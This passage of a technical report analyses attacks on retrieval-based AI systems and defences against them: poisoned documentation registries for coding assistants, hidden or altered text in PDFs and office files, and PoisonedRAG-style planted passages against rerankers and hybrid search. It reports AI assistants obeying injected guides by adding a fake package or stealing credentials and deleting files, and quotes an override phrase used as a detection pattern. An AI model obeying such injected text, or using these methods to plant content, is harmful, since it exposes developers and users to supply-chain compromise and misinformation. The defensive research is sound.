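The prices and shares above are out of date, but anyone can still register a lapsed domain. Six of the datasets have added cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from a file's contents that change if even one character of the file changes. A downloader can compute the hash of each file it receives and discard the file if the hash doesn't match the published one. Carlini and colleagues also added this check as an option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they recorded.

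Publishing hashes helps only if people check them. Two older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshot procedure.

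### Documentation registries for coding assistants

A coding assistant's training data often describes an old version of a software library (ready-made code that other programs use), so developers connect their assistants to registries that supply current documentation on request. The assistant treats this documentation as instructions for building software, and it can usually write files and run commands on the developer's machine.

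Andrew Ng, who founded the training company DeepLearning.AI, launched one such registry, Context Hub, in early 2026. Contributors propose documents through pull requests, which are suggested changes that a maintainer can merge into the collection. In March, the developer Mickey Shmueli tested what would happen if a maintainer merged a bad document. LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, his report on the test, discloses that he runs LAP, a competing service that compiles documentation from official specifications and accepts no public contributions. He therefore stands to gain if developers stop trusting Context Hub, but his detection method was mechanical and he provides the results of individual runs for others to check.

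Shmueli wrote two guides to connecting an application to a payment or banking service, one for Stripe and one for the less familiar Plaid. In each guide, he named a software package that did not exist and told the assistant to record it as a requirement in the project's instruction file, which the assistant reads at the start of every session. He served the guides from his own machine through Context Hub's software, so neither entered the public registry.

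He then asked three of Anthropic's models, Haiku (the smallest), Sonnet and Opus (the most capable), to set up a project from each guide. Each model ran ten times per guide at each of four effort levels, for a total of 240 runs, all in isolated containers. A script searched the resulting files for the false package's name. The table combines the two guides, with 80 runs per model.

| Model | Added the false package to the project's code or package list | Added it to the instruction file | Warned the developer |
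|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 (100%) | 71 (89%) | 0 |
| Sonnet | 35 (44%) | 46 (58%) | 38 (48%) |
| Opus | 0 | 15 (19%) | 39 (49%) |

In some runs, Sonnet warned the developer that the package looked suspicious but added it anyway. Opus never added it to the code, but with the Stripe guide it wrote the package into the instruction file in 15 of 40 runs. That file is usually kept with the project, so colleagues who copy the project would receive the false requirement too, as would their assistants. Deleting the document from the registry would not remove the requirement from the instruction file.

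In a real attack, the attacker would publish a malicious package under the invented name. That package could run code as soon as a developer took the routine step of installing the project's packages. Shmueli did not publish one, so his test stopped before any harm could occur.

Shmueli's prompts favoured the attack by telling the models always to consult Context Hub and to follow the setup steps in its documents. A developer who relies on the service might well give similar instructions, but the rates could be lower without them. The Stripe and Plaid guides also differed in structure, so the difference in their results may have little to do with how well the models know each service. Models released since March may behave differently.

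The 100% for Haiku is the chance of success once a false document is in the registry. An attacker's overall chance also depends on whether the maintainers accept the document, which the test doesn't measure. LAP reports that maintainers merged documentation, sometimes their own, within hours, while three proposed security fixes sat without review. It doesn't give the share of pull requests that they merged. Shmueli told The Register, as quoted in SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks*, that he had found no evidence of automated scanning but could not be sure what happened internally.

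Two months later, Gen Agent Trust Hub's automated audit *context-hub* (2026) rated a Context Hub add-on for AI agents as safe. Despite this rating, the audit noted that the add-on tells the agent to treat fetched documentation as authoritative, which leaves an opening for indirect prompt injection.

### ContextCrush

Attackers could get text into Context7, a similar service from Upstash, without any maintainer's approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* explains that anyone with an account on GitHub, the code-sharing site, could register a library there. The library's owner could also write rules to help AI assistants interpret its documentation. Context7 passed these rules unchanged to every assistant that looked up the library.

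To test this, researchers at Noma, the firm that found GeminiJack, registered a library with malicious rules. When an assistant looked up the library, it searched the developer's machine for files containing passwords and keys, sent their contents to the researchers' repository and then deleted local files. Noma also warned that an attacker can manipulate the popularity rankings and trust scores that developers use to judge whether a library is genuine.

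Noma disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026, and five days later Upstash released a fix that sanitises the rules and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence of real attacks. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), published in August, lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected and gives a severity score of 6.4 out of 10, from the security firm VulnCheck. That seems low for a flaw that could delete the files in a developer's folders. The score's breakdown shows no damage to Context7 itself and high damage to the systems connected to it.

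The repair covers the rules, but a library's owner also supplies its ordinary documentation. A filter that looks for commands to steal files could easily let through a guide that names one extra package to install, like those in Shmueli's test.

### The Pravda network and live search

Chatbots that search the open web retrieve from pages that nobody has selected. The Pravda network's roughly 150 websites republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The group suggested, partly because the sites are awkward for people to use, that their intended audience was web crawlers and the language models trained on the text that crawlers collect.

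NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated a false claim in about 33% of 450 responses, and 56 responses linked to the network's articles. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found much lower rates. Of 416 responses from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, often with a caution about the source. The difference may come largely from the questions, since many of NewsGuard's questions either assumed that the false claim was true or asked the chatbot to help spread it. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to a shortage of reliable pages on obscure subjects, which leaves a search engine with little else to return.

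The links are good evidence that live search retrieved the network's pages. The network may also have influenced models' training, but the links aren't evidence of that. A claim repeated without a link doesn't prove it either, because the same claims circulate on many other sites. To show an effect on training, researchers would need to know what was in the training data, or at least test models with search switched off and rule out other sources. Neither study did this for a commercial chatbot.

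The two routes also differ in how many documents an attacker has to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents. About 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number was about the same for small and large models, although the large ones trained on far more clean text. That is very few documents for a training set, but *ToxicRAG* planted only one per question, and each of Shmueli's tests used a single guide.

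### Pinning and what a hash can prove

A company can protect itself against later changes to a source by pinning it, which means approving one version and using only that version until somebody approves another. The company keeps a copy of the approved text, or at least its hash, somewhere the source's owner cannot change it. When the crawler fetches the page again, the ingestion pipeline computes a new hash and compares it with the approved version's hash.

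Suppose the help-desk assistant uses a page on which the vendor tells customers where to download its network software. The company pins the page on 1 March and checks it again on 1 June. The table shows two ways an attacker might have put a false download address on the page.

| When the attacker changes the page | Address on 1 March | Address on 1 June | Hash check on 1 June | Address the assistant gives |
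|---|---|---|---|---|
| In May | True | False | Fails | True, from the pinned copy |
| In February, and the vendor corrects it in April | False | True | Fails | False, from the pinned copy |

The hash protects the company if the attacker changes the page in May. But if the attacker changed it in February, the company pinned the false address. Every check then passes until the vendor corrects the page in April, when the check blocks the correction. A hash shows only that the text has not changed since it was pinned, not whether it was true or who wrote it. The company would need a signature to verify who wrote it.

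A failed check also doesn't mean somebody attacked the page. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of the Conceptual Captions dataset with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A strict check would have thrown away 1.8 million images, nearly all of them probably harmless. Web pages have the same problem if the hash covers menus, dates and advertisements, so a company should compute the hash from the extracted text, which changes less often.

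Pinning works especially well for software documentation. A guide to version 4.2 of a library rarely needs to change after version 4.3 comes out, and a project that uses version 4.2 still needs the old guide. Pinning works badly for news, prices and security notices, where a pinned copy may be wrong because it has not been updated.

### Waiting before indexing

A company can also delay indexing new text so that other people have time to notice problems. Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad Wikipedia edits reverted in time from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism. However, they measured how long reversions took, so the percentages exclude false edits that nobody noticed.

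During the hold, the snapshot should accept corrections only from trusted editors, because an attacker could otherwise delete true text. Wikipedia could also copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would not know when to edit. Since volunteers took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit, provided the attacker didn't keep restoring it from new accounts.

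Waiting before indexing outside changes helps only if someone else catches the bad ones in the meantime. English Wikipedia has thousands of volunteers, but a little-read article or a small-language edition has few, and the vendor's site may have no outside readers who would report a wrong address. Waiting also delays urgent corrections. For coding assistants, a long delay would defeat much of the purpose of a registry that promises current documentation, though a day or two would probably do most projects little harm.

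### Checking owners and limiting sources

LAP found that Context Hub let contributors label their own documents as official. Shmueli recommends requiring contributors to prove that they control the product company's domain before they can use that label. A stranger could still write about Stripe but could not present the document as Stripe's own guide.

Such a rule has to cover every contributor. eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* describes a plugin registry where 23 plugins carried the registry's own official-looking names but belonged to unrelated accounts, because the registry did not check ownership consistently. Manifold Security examined the plugins and found no malicious code. Checking once is also not enough, because a domain can lapse and be bought by someone else. The buyer then controls the domain and will pass a new ownership check, so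 the company should record the domain's registration details when it approves a source and review the source if they change. This would also catch the lapsed documentation domain in the earlier example.

An allow-list names the sources that an assistant may use and blocks all others. Backslash Security, a firm that sells protection for AI coding tools, advises companies to manage these lists centrally rather than let each developer decide whom to trust. The list has to be specific, because allowing all of Context7 means allowing everyone who can register a library there. A list of particular libraries would have blocked the newly registered library in Noma's attack, but not malicious rules from the owner of a library already on the list.

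Carlini and colleagues mention a looser alternative for the open web, which is to trust a statement only if it appears on many websites. The Pravda network would pass a simple version of that test, because its sites carry much of the same material under many domain names. The test would have to count independent publishers, which are hard to identify automatically.

### Reviewing changes

None of these controls can verify that the approved text is correct, so somebody still has to read it. Reading only what has changed makes this practical. Suppose the vendor's site has 3,000 pages and 2% of them change each week. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each changed page needs three hours a week, compared with 150 hours to read the whole site. Software can put the riskiest changes first, such as new download addresses, commands, package names and contact details.

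LAP recommends scanning for executable instructions and unverified packages. A scanner that only checks whether a package exists would have caught both of Shmueli's guides, because he had invented the package names. But it would miss a package that an attacker had already published, so the scanner should also flag packages that are very new or that the product's owner doesn't mention.

Reviewers are most likely to miss small false statements that look like routine updates, such as a changed limit or deadline. They need something to check these against, perhaps the vendor's release notes or a contact at the vendor. For the help-desk assistant, it would be reasonable to hold back changes to download addresses, password instructions and contact details until somebody has confirmed them. Other changes could go through after a short delay, although some false statements about printer settings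 will then reach employees.

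## Parsing: when the index stores something the reader never saw

A reviewer usually checks a document in a browser, a PDF viewer or Word, but the index stores the plain text that a parser extracts from the file. The parser works from the file's internal code, and different parsers interpret that code differently. An attacker can therefore write a document that looks harmless on screen but puts a false statement into the index. A parser can also lose a true statement without any attack.

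### How a PDF can hold two texts

A PDF page stores letters as numeric codes. A viewer draws the shape that the font assigns to each code, while a parser looks up the code's character in a separate table. This table lets people search and copy text in unusual fonts, but the PDF standard does not require it to match the font. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) gives the example of a font that draws an R for a code that the table lists as an A.

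Authors can also attach replacement text to part of a page, a feature meant for accessibility and copying. A page can then display "SAFE" while a parser that supports the feature returns "FRAUD". If the table of characters is missing, the parser has to guess, perhaps from the names of the shapes in the font. One of Liu and Ming's test files displays ABC, but some parsers return CAB.

Liu and Ming catalogued 25 such mechanisms and tested them on 16 programs that process PDFs. Every mechanism produced a mismatch in at least one program. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, with 9, and PDFium, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, had the most, with 22. Eleven of the mechanisms hide text. The other 14 leave everything visible on the page, so a filter that removes hidden text doesn't catch them.

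### Hidden text that the parser reads

The simplest trick is to hide text with formatting, such as the tiny white text in AgentFlayer. An author can also make text transparent, place it beyond the edge of the page, cover it with an image or use Word's hidden text setting. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) found hidden instructions in real documents, including instructions in CVs for a language model to recommend the candidate.

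Other text is hidden for good reasons. Alternative text describes images for people who use screen readers, and ARIA attributes describe buttons and menus on web pages. Presentations have speaker notes, and spreadsheets have comments and hidden rows. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined 2,229 office files, mostly from public bodies, and found speaker notes in 71% of the presentations and hidden text in 7% of the Word documents. Rejecting every file with hidden text would have excluded most of those presentations.

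Attackers can also insert or replace individual characters. A zero-width character takes up no space on screen, so inserting one into "password" leaves the word looking normal but stops a simple search from matching it. Replacing the Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а" has the same effect. In either case, a language model may still understand the word.

### Visible text that the parser drops or changes

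A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a ZIP archive of many smaller files, with footnotes, headers and formatting rules often stored apart from the main text. A parser may read only some of these smaller files. Li put a unique marker string in each place where an office file can hold text, ran ten widely used parsers, and checked which markers appeared in their output. At least one parser read hidden text from 19 kinds of places, and at least one dropped visible text from 12.

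One of Li's test files is a pump manual whose footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. A parser that reads only the body misses that limit. An assistant can then describe the pump accurately but leave out the fact that matters most for safety. This could easily happen by accident, since 56% of the Word documents in Li's sample had footers and 13% had footnotes. The omission is also hard to notice because the answer contains no false statements.

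Switching to a parser that drops less visible text can mean indexing more hidden text. For Word files, the popular library python-docx dropped six kinds of visible text and extracted one kind of hidden text. Apache Tika, which many search systems use, dropped only one kind of visible text but extracted three kinds of hidden text.

Parsers can also change the meaning of text they keep. Excel can store 1,000,000 in a cell and display it as $1,000, a format accountants often use to show figures in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet parsers Li tested returned 1,000,000. On a slide that reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", each word can sit in its own text box, and a parser that reads the boxes in reverse order returns "Client indemnifies Contractor". If a Word file has a hidden "un" before a visible "authorized", a parser that includes hidden text returns "unauthorized".

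### A supplier's compliance report

Suppose a supplier sends the help-desk company a Word document about the security of its remote-support tool. An IT manager reads it on screen, approves it and saves it to the shared drive, and the connector copies it into the index the next day. The parser behaves as python-docx did in Li's tests.

| Part of the report | What the manager sees | What the index stores |
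|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | This report describes our security controls. | The same sentence |
| Hidden sentence | Nothing | We completed a SOC 2 Type II audit in June. |
| Footnote | Do not install the tool on payroll computers until our audit is complete. | Nothing |

In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an outside auditor examines how a company's security controls worked over a period of time. A payroll clerk asks the assistant whether the tool has passed a security audit and whether she can install it. The assistant finds the report and tells her about an audit that was never finished, and it doesn't warn her about payroll computers. It can also cite a document that the IT manager approved.

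A filter for injected instructions would probably miss the hidden sentence because it contains no command, and a hash check would pass because the file hasn't changed since it was approved. Word can display hidden text, but the manager would have to turn that option on.

### How often assistants repeat the parser's version

Li turned the hidden claim, the missing footer, the spreadsheet total, the reordered slide and the altered word into five attacks. He tried them on four chat assistants and four coding agents, as deployed in October 2026, with ten trials per attack and system. A trial counted as a success if the system gave the attacker's version without pointing out a discrepancy. The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials. The spreadsheet total succeeded most often, at 88%, and the hidden claim succeeded in 65% of its trials. Li used only a few documents per attack, so the percentages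 mostly measure how consistently each system handled the same files.

The software that opened the file made more difference than the model. Claude's chat assistant gave the attacker's answer in 80% of trials, but Claude Code, a coding agent from the same company, did so in 24%, because it often unpacked the file and inspected its parts. To isolate the parser's effect, Li gave three current models only the text that the parser markitdown had extracted from four of the attack files. All three gave the attacker's answer in all ten trials for each file. They answered correctly every time when Li gave them text from clean versions of the files.

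Liu and Ming found the same pattern with PDFs. On each of seven commercial services, between 12 and 21 of the 25 mechanisms succeeded at least once in ten attempts. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's own interface but only 17 through Microsoft's Azure, so a company cannot judge its risk from the name of the model.

In these tests the researchers gave each system a file directly. For an attack on a RAG system to work, the search must also retrieve the altered passage, and splitting the document into chunks can separate that passage from the words that would match a question. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested 19 ways of hiding or altering text in Word, PDF and web files on five document loaders, the components that open and parse files for a RAG system. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. They also worked on complete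 RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants.

### Stripping hidden elements and normalising characters

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tests two common repairs for web pages. Stripping removes risky attributes and elements that a browser would not display. Normalising converts characters to standard forms and deletes zero-width ones. The researchers built 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, with instructions hidden in five ways, and measured how often a model followed those instructions. The last column shows the results when every sentence of the answer must also cite a retrieved passage.

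| Where the instruction is | No defence | Stripping only | Normalising only | Both, plus citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alternative text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

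Each repair works on the tricks it targets and does almost nothing against the others, so a company needs both. The rates come from older models such as Llama 3, and current products may differ a lot. Even though the prompt told the models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, they followed a quarter of them when they had no other defence. With the defences in place, 49% of the remaining failures came from commands in the visible text, which stripping and normalising don't affect. Guo and Wei measured only whether models followed instructions, so the results don't show how often a hidden false claim would get through.

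The measured drawbacks were small. Stripping added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and normalising added 5. Together they reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

Removing hidden text could do much more harm to particular documents. If the vendor's site uses a diagram to show how to connect a router, the alternative text may be the only description the assistant can search. Many help pages also hide each answer until the reader clicks on the question, and a crude filter would delete those answers. Text that a reader can reveal with a click should stay in the index. Alternative text can stay too if the pipeline labels it as a description most readers don't see, so that a reviewer can check it separately.

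Normalising can damage text as well. The standard method, NFKC, turns 10⁵ into 105, which would be a serious error in a technical manual. Persian and several Indian languages use zero-width characters for correct spelling, so removing them can introduce misspellings. NFKC leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged, so catching look-alike letters needs an additional check. One solution is to normalise a copy for the security filters and index the original text, although zero-width characters would then remain in the index.

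### Detecting hidden text in PDFs

A filter that examines only the extracted text cannot tell that a sentence was white or off the page. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) measures how much this matters using 29,322 program-generated one-page PDFs, 9,774 of which contain hidden instructions. When given the extracted text, PromptGuard, a Meta classifier that looks for prompt injections, found only 25% of the injected files in the test set.

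The researchers' own detector uses both the text and the structure of the PDF. It found 971 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean ones, or 4%. That false-positive rate would be hard to manage in practice. If a company indexes 100,000 PDFs and 100 contain hidden instructions, the detector would flag about 4,000 clean files along with the 100 bad ones.

Results on real documents could be worse, because a single program made all the injected files. Another detector scored perfectly on the test set because it had learned to recognise marker words that the program left in the files. The researchers' main detector also did poorly on instructions spelled out by the first letters of words or lines. Given a clean file and one injected this way, it scored the injected file higher only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

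### Comparing the text with the page

Another approach is to render the page as an image, read it with optical character recognition (OCR), and compare the result with the parser's text. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, does this for passages that resemble known injections. It crops the smallest part of the page that should contain the passage and looks for words that are in the parser's text but missing from the OCR output. It detected the hidden instructions in all 26 test documents, and its false alarm rate was about 0.09% in a collection of 3,402 documents.

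PhantomLint keeps false alarms low partly by checking only passages similar to one of ten listed phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions". The supplier's claim about an audit resembles none of them, so the tool would probably miss it in its default configuration. Comparing every passage could catch the claim but would also flag OCR mistakes and many harmless hidden notes. The tool also detects only extra words, so it would not flag the missing footnote.

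A company can avoid the parser by indexing only what OCR or a vision model reads from the page images. Liu and Ming call this the strongest defence, provided the system does it for every document. Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 of their mechanisms in documents of up to 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of them worked. The service had apparently switched to extracting text, and it gave users no sign of the change.

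That switch may have been a way to save money. Drawing and reading the pages took Liu and Ming more than 20 seconds per PDF. Their alternative, a scanner that looks for suspicious structures in the file, takes less than 0.3 seconds. It flagged replacement text or altered character tables in only 0.46% of ordinary web PDFs. But it also flagged unusual fonts in 6.8% of academic papers, and all 30 of the flagged papers that the researchers inspected were harmless. The scanner is therefore better for choosing which files need a full comparison than for blocking files.

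For office files, Li built a tool called Prism that uses the rules of the file format to work out what the reader would see. It takes about half a millisecond per document. On 28 new attack files, three models gave the attacker's answer in all 84 trials with ordinary extracted text and in none with Prism's text. Prism's checking mode, which compares another parser's output with its own, flagged 5 of 193 harmless files.

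When text boxes could appear in more than one order, Prism cannot work out the layout from the file alone and has to draw the page, which takes about 12 seconds. Nearly all presentations need this, so 10,000 of them would take about 33 hours on one machine. Prism also leaves out alternative text, because Word does not normally display it.

### Showing reviewers the extracted text

The IT manager could have caught both problems in the supplier's report if the approval screen had shown her the text about to enter the index. Using a comparison like Prism's, the screen could highlight the hidden sentence and the missing footnote beside the displayed page, so she wouldn't have to read the whole report twice. None of these studies measured how well reviewers do with such a screen. Checking the differences would take little time for a report with two and much more for a large spreadsheet with hundreds.

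The approval should cover the extracted text as well as the file, because a new parser version may extract different text from the same file. When the company updates its parser, it should parse the approved documents again and review any changes.

A company that buys its assistant may be unable to see the extracted text. It can still upload a harmless test file with a different word in each hidden place and footnote, and ask the assistant which words it can find. Liu and Ming used a four-page PDF of this kind to tell all 16 of their programs apart. The company should repeat the test now and then, since vendors can change their parsers without notice.

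### When the file attacks the parser

A parser is also software that opens files from strangers, so it can have ordinary security flaws. In August 2025 the Apache Software Foundation disclosed a critical flaw in its Tika parser, CVE-2025-54988. A PDF can contain a form written in XML, a format that lets a document refer to other files or addresses. Vulnerable versions of Tika followed these references, so a malicious PDF could make the parser read private files on its server or send requests to internal systems. Version 3.2.2 fixed the flaw, but that December Apache warned in a second advisory that people who had updated Tika's PDF module and not its core library were still vulnerable.

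The help-desk company's parser opens attachments that anyone can email to the support mailbox, so it should run in an isolated environment without network access, connector tokens or the index password. It only needs to receive one file and return text, which a separate program can check and write to the index. Limits on time and memory would stop one bad file from holding up the rest. LM Studio, an application for running models on a personal computer, timed out on three of Liu and Ming's 25 test files.

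Starting a fresh environment for every file slows a large crawl, so a company might reserve it for files from outside. An attacker who took over the parser in a fresh environment could still return false text for the malicious file, but could not read the rest of the index or change the text of the next document.

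## What a planted document can do once it is indexed

A planted document can change an answer only if the search ranks one of its chunks in the top-k and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Most later attacks try to meet both conditions with fewer documents or against more complicated systems.

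### Getting retrieved and being believed

Zou and colleagues built each planted text from two parts. One resembles the question, and the other states the false answer in about 30 words. The first part alone would be returned by the search but give the model no answer to copy, and the second alone might have too little in common with the question to rank highly. They tested the second part beforehand by giving it to a language model as its only source, and rewrote it if the model didn't give the false answer. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

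They also planted each part separately. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, a public set of questions people typed into Google, with Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers.

| Planted text | Share of retrieved chunks that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False claim only | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

The first part isn't always necessary. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, the false claim alone was similar enough to the questions and succeeded every time.

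The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions that receive the attacker's chosen answer, so any other wrong answer counts as a failure. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the response contained the chosen answer. When they read the responses themselves, the rates for this attack were within five percentage points of those from the matching rule.

### The 2024 result

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three datasets and planted five texts for each question. The datasets' collections held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. The attacker could not read the collection or query the system. The attack succeeded for 88% to 99% of the questions, depending on the dataset and on which of eight models wrote the answers. The models, which included GPT-4, PaLM 2 and versions of Llama 2, all date from 2023 or earlier.

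The system passed five chunks to the model, the same number the attacker had planted. As the table shows, 96% of the chunks retrieved for Natural Questions were planted, so the model rarely had a true passage to compare with the false ones. When the researchers set the system to retrieve more than five chunks, the model received more true passages and the attack succeeded less often. The success rate was also lower, at 52% to 72%, against an agent that could search several times before answering.

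### Why a large corpus offers little protection

Suppose an employee asks the help-desk assistant which number to call about a stolen laptop, and the assistant retrieves five chunks. The best legitimate chunks have similarity scores of 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.74. An attacker opens tickets that give a false phone number.

| Planted chunks in the top five | Honest chunk that the lowest-scoring one must beat | Score to beat |
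|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fifth best | 0.74 |
| 2 | Fourth best | 0.79 |
| 3 | Third best | 0.82 |
| 4 | Second best | 0.86 |
| 5 | Best | 0.91 |

In general, m planted chunks enter the top-k if the lowest-scoring one scores higher than the honest chunk ranked k − m + 1. If the attacker opens five tickets that all score 0.80, only two get in, because three honest chunks score higher. All five tickets would have to score above 0.91 to push every honest chunk out of the top five.

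This rule does not depend on the size of the index. If the index holds 20,000 honest chunks, five tickets are about 0.025% of the total. Adding two million chunks about printers would cut that share to about 0.00025% without changing any score in the table. The attack would be harder if the company added good pages about stolen laptops, because the tickets would have to beat higher scores. The easiest questions to attack are therefore those that the company's own documents barely cover.

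Two studies from autumn 2026, *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) and *ToxicRAG*, provide a rough check. Both reran the PoisonedRAG attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with one planted text per question instead of five. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* searched the full collections, whereas *ToxicRAG* kept little more than the passages needed for its 100 questions.

| Dataset | Honest passages, full collection | Success rate | Honest passages, reduced collection | Success rate |
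|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 34% | 115–127 | 30% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 33% | 200 | 22% |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 8.8 million | 14% | 9,139 | 34% |

In the smallest index, the 100 planted texts made up nearly half of the content, yet the attack did no better than in an index of 2.7 million passages. Both indexes contained the passages that answered the questions, the ones a planted text has to compete with. The comparison is imperfect because the studies used different embedding models and judged success differently, and the MS MARCO results suggest the opposite. Even so, the number of planted texts seems to matter much more than their share of the corpus. With five texts per question, the original attack succeeded on at least 88% of the questions in each of the three datasets.

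### Chunking and reranking

The 2024 system searched short passages and sent the top results straight to the model. Many products split longer documents into chunks, which can separate the two parts of a planted text. Some then use a reranker, a second model that reads the question and a chunk together and scores how well the chunk answers it. Reranking is too slow for a whole index, so the system applies it only to the results of an ordinary search.

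*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, June 2026) compared a simple retrieval system with one that added chunking and reranking. On Natural Questions, the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 86–93% to 12–15%, depending on the model. The success rate of another attack, Joint-GCG, fell from at least 90% to 28–33%.

The researchers measured the damage from chunking by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity to it. A value near 1 means that at least one chunk matches the question about as well as the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, or roughly 20 words, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.32. Chunks generally needed about 0.70 to get past the reranker.

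Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for the fuller system. They wrote each passage to make sense by itself and answer the question, and adjusted the wording against a reranker of their own. As they did this, they moved the chunk boundaries at random so that the text would work wherever the target system cut it. The attack succeeded in 89–96% of attempts across three datasets and six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. When they optimised the text only for search similarity, the success rate with GPT-4o was 14%, about the same as for PoisonedRAG.

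The smallest chunks reduced the stronger attack's success to about 80–86%. Embedding the whole document before cutting it into chunks reduced this further, to 70–77%, because each chunk's embedding then also reflected the surrounding text. However, the main version of the attack assumes that the attacker has models of the same type as the target's. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its discussion gives the older attacks a success rate of 13–35% without reranking, but its results show 84–96%. The explanation of why the older attacks fail is plausible, but other researchers need to confirm the exact figures.

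Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found that reranking had much less effect. They trained a small language model to write planted texts, rewarding it for texts that ranked highly, produced the false answer and read naturally. The training also covered rephrased questions and texts cut in two at random places. With one text of about 30 words per question, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on a set of questions about Harry Potter, compared with 54% for the best earlier attack. With a reranker, the rates were 78% and 55%.

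The difference may come from what the rerankers did. Nie and colleagues used theirs to decide which chunks to discard, while the one in Hu and colleagues' test seems mainly to have reordered the chunks, which made little difference to the answer. A company that buys a reranker for security should check that it removes low-scoring chunks. Even then, a short false statement that answers the question directly is the sort of text a reranker is designed to rank highly.

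Hu and colleagues also used planted texts to influence opinions, raising the share of negative answers one model gave to controversial questions from 6% to 60%. A fact-checker may find no false statement in such answers.

### Adding keyword search

Hybrid search combines embeddings with keyword matching. The usual keyword method, BM25, gives a document a higher score when it shares words with the question, especially rare words. After scaling both scores to a range from 0 to 1, the system combines them:

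combined score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested hybrid search, which uses only embeddings when α = 1, against an attack that uses a pair of documents. One is mostly legitimate text about a subject, and the other contains harmful advice on it. He adjusted the wording of both to influence their embeddings, then added them to 67,941 posts from a computer security forum.

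With embeddings alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attempts, or 38%. With hybrid search, they never both did at any of the three values of α Thornton tried. The attack had improved the documents' embeddings without adding enough of the words that BM25 matches. He then optimised the documents for both the embedding and BM25 parts of the score.

| Attack and search method | Documents in the index | Both planted documents in the top five | Both in the top five and seldom retrieved for harmless questions |
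|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for embeddings, embedding search | 67,941 | 38% | 6% |
| Optimised for embeddings, hybrid search | 67,941 | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised for both, hybrid search | 2,000 | 100% | 20–44% |

Thornton reports that hybrid search cut the attack from 38% to 0%, and that the joint attack recovered 20–44%. The 38% counts only whether the planted documents were retrieved, while the 20–44% also requires that they stay out of the results for most harmless questions. The original attack succeeded only 6% of the time by that stricter measure. The joint attack always succeeded when only retrieval counted, but this was in a sample of 2,000 documents, where it had less competition, so the results can't show how well it would do in the full index. All of these percentages measure retrieval rather than the model's answers, so none is an attack success rate.

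Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or lower, but his test results make the choice less clear. An α of 0.7 stopped the original attack just as completely and held the joint attack to 20%, compared with 36% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3. A lower α gives keywords more weight, which helps an attacker who knows which words to include.

An attacker can match the keywords in an employee's question without any optimisation, simply by repeating the question in a false ticket. Zhao and colleagues' attack worked well against a system that used only BM25 keyword search. Hybrid search is worth using if it also improves ordinary results, which Thornton did not measure. But it mainly blocks texts written to exploit embeddings, so a plain false statement can still get through.

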